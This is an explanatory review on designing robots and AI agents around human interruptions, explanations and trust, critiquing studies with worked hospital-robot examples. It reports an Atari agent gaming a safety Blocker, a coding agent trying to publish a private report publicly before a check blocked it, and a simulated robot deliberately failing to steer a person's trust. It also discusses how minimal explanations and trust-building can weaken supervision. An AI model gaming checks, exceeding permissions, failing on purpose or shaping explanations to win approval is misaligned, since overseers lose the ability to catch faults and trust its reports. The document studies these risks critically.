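In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested a system that plans around people's departures from its instructions. Workers in the warehouses of Alibaba, a Chinese online retailer, get instructions from an algorithm on which items to pack in which box and in what order. They deviated from these instructions for 5.8% of packages.

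Sun and colleagues identify two kinds of deviation. Sometimes workers used a smaller box than the algorithm specified because they knew that some items could be folded or squashed, which the algorithm didn't account for. At other times, they were unable or unwilling to follow a complicated instruction exactly. For instance, taking a larger box may save the effort of fitting everything into a small one.

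The new algorithm predicted which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. The researchers randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. According to the university news article *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020), the algorithm could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

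This is good evidence that planning around people can improve results in a real workplace, although the effects are modest. The design sensibly targeted only moves to larger boxes. Workers could still use a smaller box when they saw that the items would fit, so the company kept the benefit of their knowledge.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that the algorithm targeted orders whose predicted chance of being overruled was above 50%. If so, its predictions were too high, because workers using the old algorithm moved only 29.5% of the targeted packages to a larger box. The 50% cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary, because the right cut-off depends on how much harm an interruption does and how good the alternatives are. On route A, the robot should change its plan once the chance of a halt passes 24%, but in a task where halts do little damage, it might reasonably accept an 80% chance.

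Planning ahead could bring larger gains for the robot, because a halted robot can block a corridor, while a packer who switches boxes loses a little time. But a packing error is much less serious than a missed fault, and the experiment can't show whether such a system would keep people alert to dangerous faults.

### Learning which actions lead to interruptions

The planning rule requires someone to say what each outcome is worth. Some methods avoid this by learning directly from past interruptions.

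In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) taught a small wheeled robot to drive along pavements. A person followed with a remote control and took over when the robot hit an obstacle or drove into the street or a driveway, or was about to. Six hours of driving covered 17.4 km and included 1,926 of these takeovers, called disengagements, or about one every 9 metres. A neural network trained on these records predicted how likely a disengagement was at each step, given a camera image and a planned sequence of steering commands. The robot searched thousands of possible sequences for one with a low total predicted likelihood of disengagement, carried out the first command in that sequence and planned again.

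On 2.3 km of unfamiliar pavement, the robot using LaND averaged 87.5 metres before a disengagement. A robot trained to imitate the steering in the same records, excluding anything within 2 metres of a disengagement, averaged 13.4 metres, and one using an earlier reinforcement-learning method averaged 2 metres. In a separate test on 1.3 km of new pavement, further training raised LaND's average from 101.2 to 218.3 metres, although the researchers trained and tested it on the same stretch.

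LaND can also account for where the robot is supposed to go, but Kahn and colleagues gave this zero weight because their routes had no junctions. Their robot therefore chose its actions only to avoid disengagements. It still made progress because it controlled only its direction and could not stop. A delivery robot that can stay in the pharmacy also needs an objective that includes making the delivery, because otherwise it could avoid disengagements by never leaving.

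LaND's predicted probabilities of disengagement also tend to be too high to use directly as h. The researchers trained the network on batches in which half the examples ended in a disengagement, so that it would see enough of them. The predictions can still rank one path above another, which is all LaND uses them for, but a designer would have to correct them before comparing a likely halt with a slower route.

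In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) use interruptions as a reward signal. The action just before an intervention scores −1, every other action scores 0, and the robot learns to maximise its total score without having to copy what the person did next. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, copying her would teach the car to brake hard at the last moment, whereas the penalty teaches it not to get so close.

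RLIF can produce a robot that performs much better than its supervisor. In one simulation, a two-legged robot learned to walk under a supervisor whose walking scored about 20 on a scale where 100 is expert level. RLIF scored 103, while HG-DAgger, which imitates the supervisor's corrections, scored 12. With a human supervising a real robot arm, RLIF learned in about 20 minutes to insert a peg into a tight hole, and it succeeded in all 20 trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success.

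RLIF scored 103 with a simulated supervisor that walked badly but judged walking well. The score fell to 34 when Luo and colleagues gave the supervisor poor judgement as well, and to 19 when the supervisor intervened at random. RLIF can therefore work with a person who is bad at the task, as long as that person knows when to step in.

Even experienced people may not time their interventions as RLIF assumes. When progress stalled and the supervisors in *Q-OIL* stepped in, the robot's individual actions were about as good as at other times. Giving −1 to the last action before they intervened would therefore often penalise the wrong action.

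The *Q-OIL* method instead gives a bonus to the person's actions during a takeover, which encourages the robot to try similar actions without treating them as ideal. The robot could then learn to get stuck so that someone takes over and earns it the bonus. The method prevents this by leaving the bonus out when it calculates the value of later states. Its success rates were 10–50% higher than those of competing methods.

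### Learning to do the supervisor's job

Another approach is to train a second system to block the actions that a person would have blocked. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this on three Atari games. They defined an outcome in each game as a catastrophe, such as the player's paddle going near the bottom of the screen in Pong. For about 4.5 hours, a person watched the agent learn to play, replaced catastrophic actions with safe ones and penalised the agent for attempting them. The researchers then trained a neural network called the Blocker on these decisions, and it took over from the person.

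The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, it reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. Without supervision, agents had more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Saunders and colleagues set the Blocker's threshold low so that it would miss as few catastrophes as possible, accepting that it would sometimes stop a harmless action. In a hospital, a threshold set this way would produce extra false alarms.

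They also tested agents that received large penalties for catastrophes but were not blocked from causing them. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this seems to happen because an agent that has learned to avoid a catastrophe stops experiencing it, gradually forgets how to avoid it, and has to learn again. A penalty is therefore a poor substitute for a working stop button.

An early Blocker for Road Runner failed because the agent could score more by dying and repeating the first level. The Blocker prevented the usual way of dying, but after 16 million frames the agent found a spot in the top right corner where it could wait for the Coyote to kill it without triggering the Blocker. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 frames of training data and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

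This approach requires much more human supervision when faults are rare. The supervision time is the time per observation, multiplied by the number of observations per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes needed to train the Blocker. In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. If the agent had already been attempting a catastrophe only once in 100,000 observations, the same training would have taken about 110 days. A good delivery robot would have the same problem because its serious faults would be too rare to provide much training data for a Blocker.

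Later work has automated more of the supervisor's role. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to decide when a robot arm should act on its own policy and when it needs help. The agent can also provide that help by steering the arm back towards a recorded successful attempt or running a programmed routine. Across five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, the arm succeeded 89.67% of the time, with a human intervention rate of 0.77%. A method that relied on a human supervisor throughout succeeded 83.67% of the time, with an intervention rate of 54.03%.

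The agent could have come to rely on the automatic help and failed to detect that the arm's own policy was improving. Lin and colleagues therefore have the agent regularly leave the arm to work alone, and they lengthen these periods if the arm does well. The delivery robot could test route A in the same way. A person can still override the arm, but the low intervention rate doesn't show how many faults that person would catch after watching it run by itself for hours.

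### When the lessons are wrong

LaND, RLIF and the Blocker all learn from mistaken interruptions as if they were correct. In every 100 runs on route A, the nurse halts 9 faulty runs and 36 sound ones, so RLIF would give four-fifths of its penalties to sound runs. LaND would correctly predict a halt near the stairs but plan as though the robot had failed. Both methods would count the one faulty run that the nurse misses as a success.

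A Blocker trained on the nurse's decisions might do even more harm, because it would learn to halt the robot near the stairs and would keep doing so at night, when no nurse was there to be alarmed. Showing the robot's next turn on a screen could reassure a nurse, but it would not affect a Blocker that had learned to react to the stairs.

Recent research has focused on poorly timed interventions. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* finds that late interventions are less useful for teaching a robot to avoid errors. Its method uses rough information about the delay to work out which earlier states the robot should have avoided, and it did better in simulation than methods that ignore delays. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for learning from people who intervene inconsistently. The system learns the range of results an action might have, instead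 of only the average, and explores cautiously.

These methods don't solve the problem on route A. Inconsistent mistakes can partly cancel out over many interventions, but the nurse misreads the same turn the same way each time, so more data would only reinforce the wrong lesson. Correcting the labels by hand, as Saunders and colleagues did, is also harder in a hospital. They could look at a frame and see whether the action was catastrophic, whereas someone reviewing a halt has to work out what the robot would have done next.

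The designer can avoid much of the trouble by estimating the two parts of the planning rule from separate data. Records of halts are good evidence for h, even when the halts are mistaken. The values should come from finished deliveries, inspections and simulations of what would have happened without the halt. A false alarm then raises h for route A but leaves a finished delivery there worth 10. The robot can still work out that an explanation is worthwhile, and if the nurse later stops misreading the turn, it only has to lower h to start using the route again.

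## Making behaviour understandable, explaining it and asking first

When the nurse stops the robot on route A, it is usually because the robot surprised her. The robot can avoid surprising her by doing what she expects, explaining what it does, or asking before it starts. Doing what she expects may mean taking a slower route, while explaining and asking take up her attention.

### Plans that make sense to an onlooker

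*Explicable planning* treats the robot and the person as having two different models of the same job. The robot's model contains its map, its abilities and the cost of each action. The person's model of the robot may be out of date or simply wrong. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, have the robot choose the plan that minimises

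cost of the plan + α × distance from the plan the person expects

The cost comes from the robot's own model, and α is the weight the designer gives to surprise. When α is zero, the robot chooses its lowest-cost plan.

The expected plan exists only in the person's head, so Zhang and colleagues ask people to go through a plan and name the task each action serves. The *explicability score* is the share of actions that people can connect to a task.

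In Zhang and colleagues' example, a rover on a map of nine squares has to put a box into storage and observe two marked squares. It drives to the nearest box and loads it, and an onlooker expects it to go to the storage area next. Instead it drives to another square, which she can explain because the rover is now closer to a square it has to observe. Then it drives straight back, which makes no sense to her. Three of the four actions are explicable, so the explicability score so far is 0.75. *Predictability* is scored separately, by whether the onlooker correctly guessed the next task, and the rover's third action was not predictable because she expected it to go to storage.

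Suppose route A takes six moves, and the nurse can't see the point of the two that lead towards the stairs, so it scores 4/6. Route B takes nine moves that all make sense to her, so it scores 1. If each move adds 1 to a route's total, and the distance (one minus the score) is multiplied by α and added too, the total is 6 + α/3 for route A and 9 for route B. The robot should take route B only if α is above 9.

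Choosing α is awkward for the same reason as choosing a flat penalty for interruptions. Surprise is harmful on route A because it leads to halts, so the designer would do better to use the score to help predict h, the chance of a halt, and leave the outcome values unchanged. The score is also an average. If one move in a delivery of twenty looks like the start of a fall, the delivery still scores 0.95, even though that one move is enough to make the nurse press the button.

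### Learning the score from people

Zhang and colleagues trained a statistical model on labelled plans so that a planner could estimate the score of a new one. They tested it on a robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy but looked the same as the light ones, so the robot's optimal plan, which avoided lifting the heavy ones, seemed roundabout to anyone watching. Thirteen people labelled videos of the robot building eight towers, using both the optimal plan and an explicable plan for each. The optimal plans had an average score of 0.78 and the explicable plans 0.98. The same people also rated how comprehensible each plan was out of 10, giving the optimal plans an average of 6.9 and the explicable plans 9.7.

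The explicable tower plans took more effort because the robot had to move heavy blocks. In a separate simulation with the rover, Zhang and colleagues reported that the more understandable plans were about 10% longer, although their averages for six trials give a figure of 6.5%.

In *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016) instead built an explicit model of what people expect. They asked 20 licensed drivers how a self-driving car should behave, and built a planning model from the majority answers. They then measured how far each of the car's plans was from the nearest plan in that model, using three measures that compared the sets of actions, how each action made the next one possible, and the sequence of situations. They trained a regression model on these distances to predict the scores people gave the plans.

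A single measure would miss a lot. A car that signals after changing lanes performs the same actions as one that signals first, so the distance between their sets of actions is zero, even though the order is wrong. Signalling first makes the plan no less efficient, and such improvements turned out to be common. On 13 test problems, people always scored the explicable plan higher than the most efficient plan, and on six of them the two were equally efficient. A designer should look for changes like this before making a robot follow a less efficient plan.

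In a second experiment, an office robot carried drinks and electronic devices. Its most efficient plan put both on one tray, while the explicable plan used separate trips. People gave some of the lowest scores to plans that stacked cups on top of devices, with good reason, because the drink could spill. A low score can therefore mean that the robot's model is missing something. The designer should check whether people's surprise is justified before making the robot plan around it.

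The participants in these studies judged videos, simulations and pictures, and none of them had a stop button. The results show that people understood the explicable plans better, but it is only a reasonable guess that they would have halted those plans less often.

### Motion that reveals the next move

A robot can also make its intentions clearer without changing its route. Motion is *legible* if an observer can quickly and confidently infer the robot's intention from it, and predictable if it matches what someone who already knew that intention would expect. On route A, driving down the middle of the corridor and turning at the last moment is predictable to the engineer who drew the map. Drifting towards the left-hand wall ten metres earlier is a little slower, but it shows the nurse that the robot is about to turn left.

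*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) models the observer's inference with a form of the softmax rule. The probability she gives to an intention is proportional to exp(−C/λ), where C measures how poorly the observed motion suits that intention and λ measures how inattentive she is. Suppose that, for the drift to the left, C is 2 lower if the robot is about to turn than if it is heading for the stairs. The nurse then gives the turn a probability of 88% when λ is 1, but 62% when she is reading a chart and λ is 4.

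They tested several kinds of legible motion on 45 people who walked up and down a hallway two metres wide, meeting a slow robot head-on each time. One version signalled which end of the hallway it was heading for, which was useless because people could already see that. They rated it less competent than the versions that showed which side they would pass on and adapted to the walker's movements. Likewise, the nurse needs to know that the hospital robot is about to turn, but hardly needs to know which ward it will go to afterwards.

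A second group of 45 walked the same hallway while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. Goyal and colleagues measured how early the person and robot were on course to pass each other at a comfortable distance. In the distracted group, this was 2.35 seconds before their closest approach with the best legible version and 0.81 seconds with a robot that made no attempt to be legible, compared with 1.63 and 0.28 seconds in the undistracted group. Unlike the undistracted group, the distracted walkers did not rate the legible versions higher. The researchers found no significant evidence that distraction changed the benefit of any version.

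This is encouraging for a busy ward, and it suggests that the benefit could fail to show up in a satisfaction survey. But the best version also did more of the avoiding, which may partly explain why people had more room. When the researchers asked the undistracted group whether they could quickly tell where the robot was heading, the answers didn't differ significantly between versions.

### Telling people the fewest facts

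When the plan a person expects is too inefficient, the robot can keep its own plan and correct the person's understanding of the situation. In *model reconciliation*, an explanation is a set of changes to the person's model that makes the robot's plan the best one in that model too. The smallest such set is a *minimally complete explanation*.

Suppose the nurse knows that the service corridor is a short cut, but doesn't know that it turns left before the stairs, that the robot has new wheels, or that another ward has moved. The turn is the only missing fact she needs, and a screen that listed all three would waste her time. To keep her from pressing the button, the robot only has to convince her that route A is safe, not that it is the best route.

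Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tested the idea in a mock rescue. A robot inside a damaged building knows which passages are blocked, while its commander outside has an old map. The researchers first asked 22 people to write the robot's explanations. Those given no restrictions mostly listed every difference between the maps, while those told to use as little information as possible mostly produced minimally complete explanations.

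Another 27 people then played the commander. For each of 12 maps, they decided whether the robot's plan was the best available or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 each time they asked for an explanation. People who asked for an explanation usually answered correctly. Participants asked much less often when the plan was the best one on their own map, but they still asked about a third of the time, perhaps because checking a route by eye takes effort.

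The plans in this experiment show how cost and explanation trade off:

| Plan | Average facts to explain | Average cost of plan |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| What the commander expects | 0 | 16 |

If explaining a fact has a cost below 2, the lowest-cost plan is best overall. Between 2 and 7.5, the compromise is best, and above 7.5 the robot should do what the commander expects. Explaining the first fact saves 7.5 by itself, far more than any of the others. The thresholds are rough because the averages come from different sets of maps. Reading a line on a screen takes a nurse very little effort on a quiet afternoon. During an emergency, the distraction may outweigh what the robot would save, and the robot should take the main corridor. Once she has seen it make the turn a few times, it may not need to explain.

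### When a question is worth asking

An explanation helps when a person misunderstands the system, but with software agents the problem is often that the agent lacks information about what the person would object to. Anthropic describes a case in which its coding agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automatic check blocked the attempt and prompted the user for a decision. The user could hardly have been expected to predict the attempt to publish, and stopping the agent afterwards might have been too late to keep the report private.

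Let p be the chance that the user would object to an action, L the loss if she finds out only after it has begun, and q the cost of asking. Ignoring her possible mistakes, the agent should ask if

p × L > q

If a question takes her one minute and undoing the action takes thirty, asking is worthwhile whenever p is above about 3%. An agent that followed this rule would ask many questions.

The rule assumes that the user reads the question. If she catches only a share r of the actions she would object to, the condition becomes r × p × L > q. If r is 0.17, the early-session refusal rate in Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, the agent should ask only if p is above 20%. At the late-session rate of 0.05, it should ask only if p is above 67%. Each question takes a minute to answer and also makes the user less likely to read the next one, so an agent that weighs its questions one at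 a time will ask too many.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention *approval fatigue*. People tired of questions also find ways to switch them off. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of the active users of its agent's command-line version had written rules that let it run shell commands without asking, and nearly all of those users had rules that allowed practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests turned off.

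*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that users' review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. The user had approved actions automatically in 80 of these, and the approval request gave too little information in 31. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

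An agent should not treat a long run of approvals as a sign that its user is content. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described giving up on reading permission requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

Being careful in other ways does little to stop developers from approving an agent's actions without a close look. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, the survey of 203 developers, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved some kind of action this way, compared with 67% of the other developers, which isn't a significant difference. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents.

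Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in a file, less often approved four types of action without checking them, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. This is a correlation in self-reported behaviour, but it makes sense because a diff gives developers something definite to check.

In the same survey, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when its instructions were ambiguous. Asking once about the whole plan may work better than asking about each command, since users of Anthropic's agent reject plans far more often than commands, although this may be because plans need changing more often. A predictor trained on data such as CowCorpus could help the agent choose when to ask.

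*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that an agent asking for permission should say whether the action can be undone. It also points out that an agent typically responds to a refusal by looking for another way to achieve the same aim, which feels like overreach if the user objected to the aim and not to the particular command. The agent should therefore find out which one the user objected to.

An automatic check can replace many of the routine questions. Anthropic's check caught 89% of the planted commands, far more than the human testers refused, but the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The agent also still has to ask about some matters of taste, such as which brand of toothpaste the user prefers, because a check for dangerous commands doesn't cover them.

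### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

The two companies' published rules for their models leave this balance largely to the model's judgement. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but they also say that asking or checking in more than necessary on simple tasks makes it annoying and less useful. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but need not fix them. Askell and Carlsmith also hold unrequested actions to a higher standard than requested ones.

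They also say that Claude should ideally raise its concerns before starting a task, much as a surgeon with doubts should decline an operation rather than stop halfway through, because an unfinished job can do more harm than a finished one or none at all. For the same reason, an agent that can foresee a user's objection should bring it up while stopping is still harmless.

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) wants the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intentions, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that an agent should fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. In the terms used above, the agent can guess when L is small and should ask when it is large. Neither company gives a threshold, and, as Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge,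 the rules describe how the companies want their models to behave, which isn't always how the models do behave.

### When an explanation wins approval for a bad plan

Anything that makes people more willing to let a robot's plan run may also make them let bad plans run. Chakraborti and colleagues' experiment can't show how serious this risk is, because every plan they showed participants could be carried out, even though they had warned that accepting an impossible one would lose 400 points. Most participants trusted the robot more by the end of the study, but they had never seen a plan they should have stopped.

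A minimal explanation can hide risks, because the robot looks for the fewest facts that make its plan look right and has no reason to include one that makes the plan look worse. Suppose it has a warning about worn brakes but rates the risk as small. If it tells the nurse only that it will turn left before the stairs, the explanation is true and reassures her, but it omits the warning that would have made her listen for grinding. If the robot's sensors have missed the wear, even a complete account of its model will mislead her.

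Explicable plans have a similar weakness. Kulkarni and colleagues mention that a system could deceive people by conforming to their mistaken expectations, as a robot with failing brakes would if it took route B as usual.

An explanation therefore has to be true and include the risks that could change the person's decision. Askell and Carlsmith's honesty rules require about the same, since they forbid creating false impressions through lies, technically true statements or selective emphasis. The robot's screen should show the brake warning next to the left turn, even though some nurses will then stop a robot that would have been fine. It shouldn't list every conceivable risk, because nobody would read the list, and it shouldn't urge the nurse to agree. The permission requests in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* described each action without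 recommending approval, which is a good default.

The person also needs a way to check what she has been told. If the nurse has been told that the robot will turn left at the fire door, and it rolls past the door, she knows at once that something is wrong. Being told only that the robot is safe gives her nothing to check against what she sees. Without the specific message, she would have to guess from the robot's speed and its distance from the stairs. The message can therefore prevent a false alarm when the robot is working properly and help her catch a fault when it isn't, provided the door is far enough from the stairs for the robot to stop in time.

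## Building trust that matches the system's ability

A nurse who has watched the robot turn left at the fire door twenty times is less likely to stop it on the twenty-first trip. The robot's early trips therefore affect how often she interrupts later ones, and a planner that looks beyond the current delivery can allow for this. It might use route B in the robot's first week and switch to route A once she has seen the robot work.

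Such a planner should not aim for as much trust as possible, because a nurse who trusts the robot completely has no reason to watch it. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for trust in AI systems, subtracts the system's estimated trustworthiness from the person's trust. A result above a chosen threshold is over-trust, and a result below the negative of that threshold is under-trust. With a threshold of 0.1, a nurse whose trust is 0.9 over-trusts a robot whose trustworthiness is 0.7, because the difference is 0.2.

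*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) gives a stricter definition from automation research, in which trust is calibrated only if the system's trustworthiness *causes* it. A nurse who trusts the robot the right amount because she likes how it looks has a gap of zero, but her trust won't fall when its brakes wear out.

### The wine glass

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that cleared a table with a human partner. The arm could handle everything on the table, but inexperienced participants stopped it from lifting a wine glass because they were afraid the arm would drop it.

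The researchers built a *trust-POMDP*, in which the person's trust is the hidden part of the state, on a scale from 1 to 7. The table holds three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or picks up the object herself. The team's reward depends on the object:

| | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
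| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot drops it | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person intervenes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After each outcome *e*, trust changes according to

next trust = αₑ × current trust + βₑ + random noise

with separate values of α and β for each outcome, such as lifting a bottle or dropping the glass. The researchers estimated these from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online and rated their trust after each object. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and it fell further if it had been high. When people intervened, it stayed level or fell slightly. Someone who always stops the robot at the glass never sees it succeed there, so unjustified distrust can last.

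Trust affects interventions in two steps:

b = S(γ × trust + η)

P(let it continue) = S(b × reward for success + (1 − b) × reward for failure)

Here b is the person's estimate of the chance that the robot will succeed, γ and η are numbers fitted for each object, and S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The second step applies the softmax rule, with the value of intervening set to zero. If b rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the predicted chance of an intervention falls from 86% to 14% for the glass but only from 35% to 29% for a bottle, so trust has a larger effect when a failure would do more damage.

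The best policy is to lift the bottles first, then the can and finally the glass. People mostly let the robot take the bottles even if they don't trust it much, and each success makes them more willing to let it take the glass. A robot that ignores trust starts with the glass because the glass has the highest reward.

Chen and colleagues compared the two policies with 201 people online and 20 in person, using a robot that never dropped anything. With the trust-POMDP, the intervention rate for the glass was 31% lower online and 71% lower in person than with the other policy. For the can, it was 54% lower online and 100% lower in person. The in-person percentages are rough because each policy had only ten participants in that setting.

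Average trust did not differ significantly between the groups, perhaps because early successes raise trust more than later ones (the primacy effect). The benefit seems to have come from participants trusting the robot enough by the time it reached for the glass. A fixed rule of doing the safest jobs first might have worked just as well, since it would have produced the same order.

The evidence for the model is weaker than the evidence for the policy. The model fitted people's choices only slightly better than one without trust (a log-likelihood of −153 against −156), despite having more parameters. It also predicts that someone certain of success would still intervene on 27% of the bottles.

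Starting with easy jobs may not help once people have lost trust. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) describes an experiment in which students supervised a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves. A model based on 33 participants estimated that low trust never recovered after a success on an easy shelf. After a success on a shelf with obstacles, it recovered 64% of the time, though with a standard error of 27 percentage points. Similarly, a nurse who has seen a robot misjudge a corner may not regain trust in it by watching it cross an empty lobby.

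### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues then supposed that the robot would drop the glass nine times out of ten. If nobody stops it, an attempt is worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 on average. An intervention is worth 0, so the robot now does better if the person steps in. Under the computed policy, the robot reaches for the glass first, before any successes have raised her trust.

The researchers next cut the reward for a bottle from 1 to 0.3 and allowed the robot to fail deliberately. Under the new policy, the robot picks up the can first to test how much the person trusts it. If she intervenes, the robot moves on to the glass, where it predicts she will intervene again. If she lets it take the can, the robot drops the bottles on purpose so that she will be more likely to stop it at the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy earned an average reward of −1.36, compared with −1.65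 for a policy that maximised trust. The researchers did not test it on people.

The lower reward for bottles makes deliberate failure much more attractive. Dropping all three bottles gives up 0.9 in reward instead of 3, so it is worthwhile if it makes the person about 12 percentage points more likely to save the glass. With the original reward, the increase would need to be about 38 points.

Both policies also do worse than having no robot, because the team would score 0 if the person cleared the whole table herself. The team would score 2.9 if the robot could leave the glass to her and she let it take everything else, but the model doesn't include that option. Chen and colleagues explain that their arm can't speak, but a red light meaning "please take this one" would have been enough.

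### Watching less as trust grows

The people in the table experiments watched every move. In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) model a supervisor who also decides whether to watch. At trust level *i*, she watches with probability ω(i), which falls as trust rises. For each task, the robot chooses among an explicable plan, its most efficient plan and a compromise between the two.

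Trust then changes by the following rules:

- After a fully explicable plan, trust rises by one level unless it is already at the top.
- After any other plan, trust rises with probability 1 − ω(i), because the supervisor didn't watch and knows only that the robot finished.
- Trust stays the same with probability ω(i) × P, where P is larger for more explicable plans.
- Trust falls by one level with probability ω(i) × (1 − P).

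The expected cost of a plan is

(1 − ω(i)) × cost of the whole plan + ω(i) × cost if she watches

If the human watches a plan that isn't fully explicable, she stops it partway. The total cost is then the cost of the robot's actions so far plus a penalty for not finishing.

Suppose route A takes six moves and route B nine, and a trip on route A that the nurse watches and halts is equivalent to 13 moves. If she watches with probability ω, route A averages 6 + 7ω moves. From their user study, Zahedi and colleagues estimated that people watched 72% of the time at the lowest of four trust levels and 23% at the highest. Route A therefore averages 11.0 moves at the lowest level and 7.6 at the highest, so the robot should take route B until trust reaches the highest level. When the nurse catches it on route A and her trust falls, the robot takes route B once to restore her trust. Over many trips,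 this approach averages 7.9 moves per trip, compared with 9 for always taking route B.

In the researchers' example, an astronaut supervises a rover on Mars without knowing that it can carry several samples at once. Under the computed policy, the rover follows the longer plan the astronaut expects at the three lower trust levels and the most efficient plan at the top level. Starting from the lowest level, this policy has an expected value of −179.34, compared with −415.89 if the rover always does what the astronaut expects.

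The user study recruited 79 people to supervise a simulated office robot for ten rounds. In each round, they could watch the robot or earn extra points by labelling images, but they lost points if the robot failed. The trust-aware robot used explicable plans at the two lower trust levels and its most efficient plans at the two higher ones. Its average total cost, including the time people spent watching, was 156, compared with 3,170 for a robot that always used explicable plans.

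The paper reports a t statistic of 9.63 for this difference, but its published averages and standard deviations don't produce that figure. Its other statistics imply that the analysis compared 18 people with 10, which gives a t of about 3.2, or 2.4 without assuming that both groups varied equally. Including all 24 and 18 people assigned to these groups would give at most about 3.7. The difference is still statistically significant, but the evidence is much weaker than the paper suggests.

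Most of the difference also comes from one map, used for the task that people saw at the highest trust level. The explicable plan for that task had a cost of 500, while the lowest-cost plan had a cost of 19. On the other three tasks, explicable plans had costs between 8 and 17. The always-explicable robot therefore incurred the cost of 500 whenever someone's trust in it reached the highest level.

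Final trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.74 with the trust-aware robot and 0.39 with a robot that always used its cheapest plan. But Zahedi and colleagues left out anyone who had watched three rounds or fewer. These were some of the most important people to study, because the method saves money by getting supervisors to watch less.

### What happens to real faults

Chen and colleagues tested a robot that always succeeded, and Zahedi and colleagues assumed that their robot's model of the task was correct. Stopping either robot was therefore unnecessary, and the experiments can't show whether people who trusted the robots more would still have caught a fault.

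There are good reasons to think they would catch fewer. The trust-POMDP represents trust in the whole robot as a single number, so safely lifting bottles makes people more willing to let it lift a glass. That was justified in the experiment, but a robot that handles bottles well can still be bad with glasses. In the other model, trust rises whenever an unwatched robot finishes its task. A nurse who finds the medicines delivered to her ward would trust the robot more, even if its brakes had nearly failed on the way.

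Failures affect trust about 1.5 times as much as successes do, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026). But if every success adds 1 and every failure subtracts 1.5, trust still grows as long as the robot succeeds more than 60% of the time. The asymmetry therefore gives little protection against a robot that works 999 times and then fails dangerously.

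*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) argues that the most important case is the user who trusts a robot too much after many routine handovers, since the hardware can wear out while the user's confidence grows. Single-session studies can't detect this overtrust. Participants in the table experiment saw the robot reach for five objects, whereas a nurse might see thousands of deliveries.

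Zahedi and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's model may be wrong. They suggest making the robot somewhat uncertain about its model, as in the off-switch game, and including a small chance that the robot fails when nobody is watching. If the penalty for such a failure is large enough, the robot should avoid building complete trust.

On the hospital routes, this would change the result. The trust-building policy reduces the share of trips the nurse watches from 72% to about 29%. Suppose one trip in 100 has a fault, and she prevents a loss worth 500 moves if she is watching. The reduction in watching then loses about 2.2 moves per trip, twice the 1.1 that the policy saves. (This leaves out the value of her time.)

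The reply has two weaknesses. First, the designer has to estimate how often the robot fails in ways its model doesn't include, and the nurse is there partly because nobody knows how often that happens. Second, the model gives the robot no honest way to keep trust down. An explicable plan always raises trust, so the robot can keep the nurse watching only by letting her see it do something strange, which would bring back the deliberate failures of the table-clearing robot.

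### When planning around trust becomes manipulation

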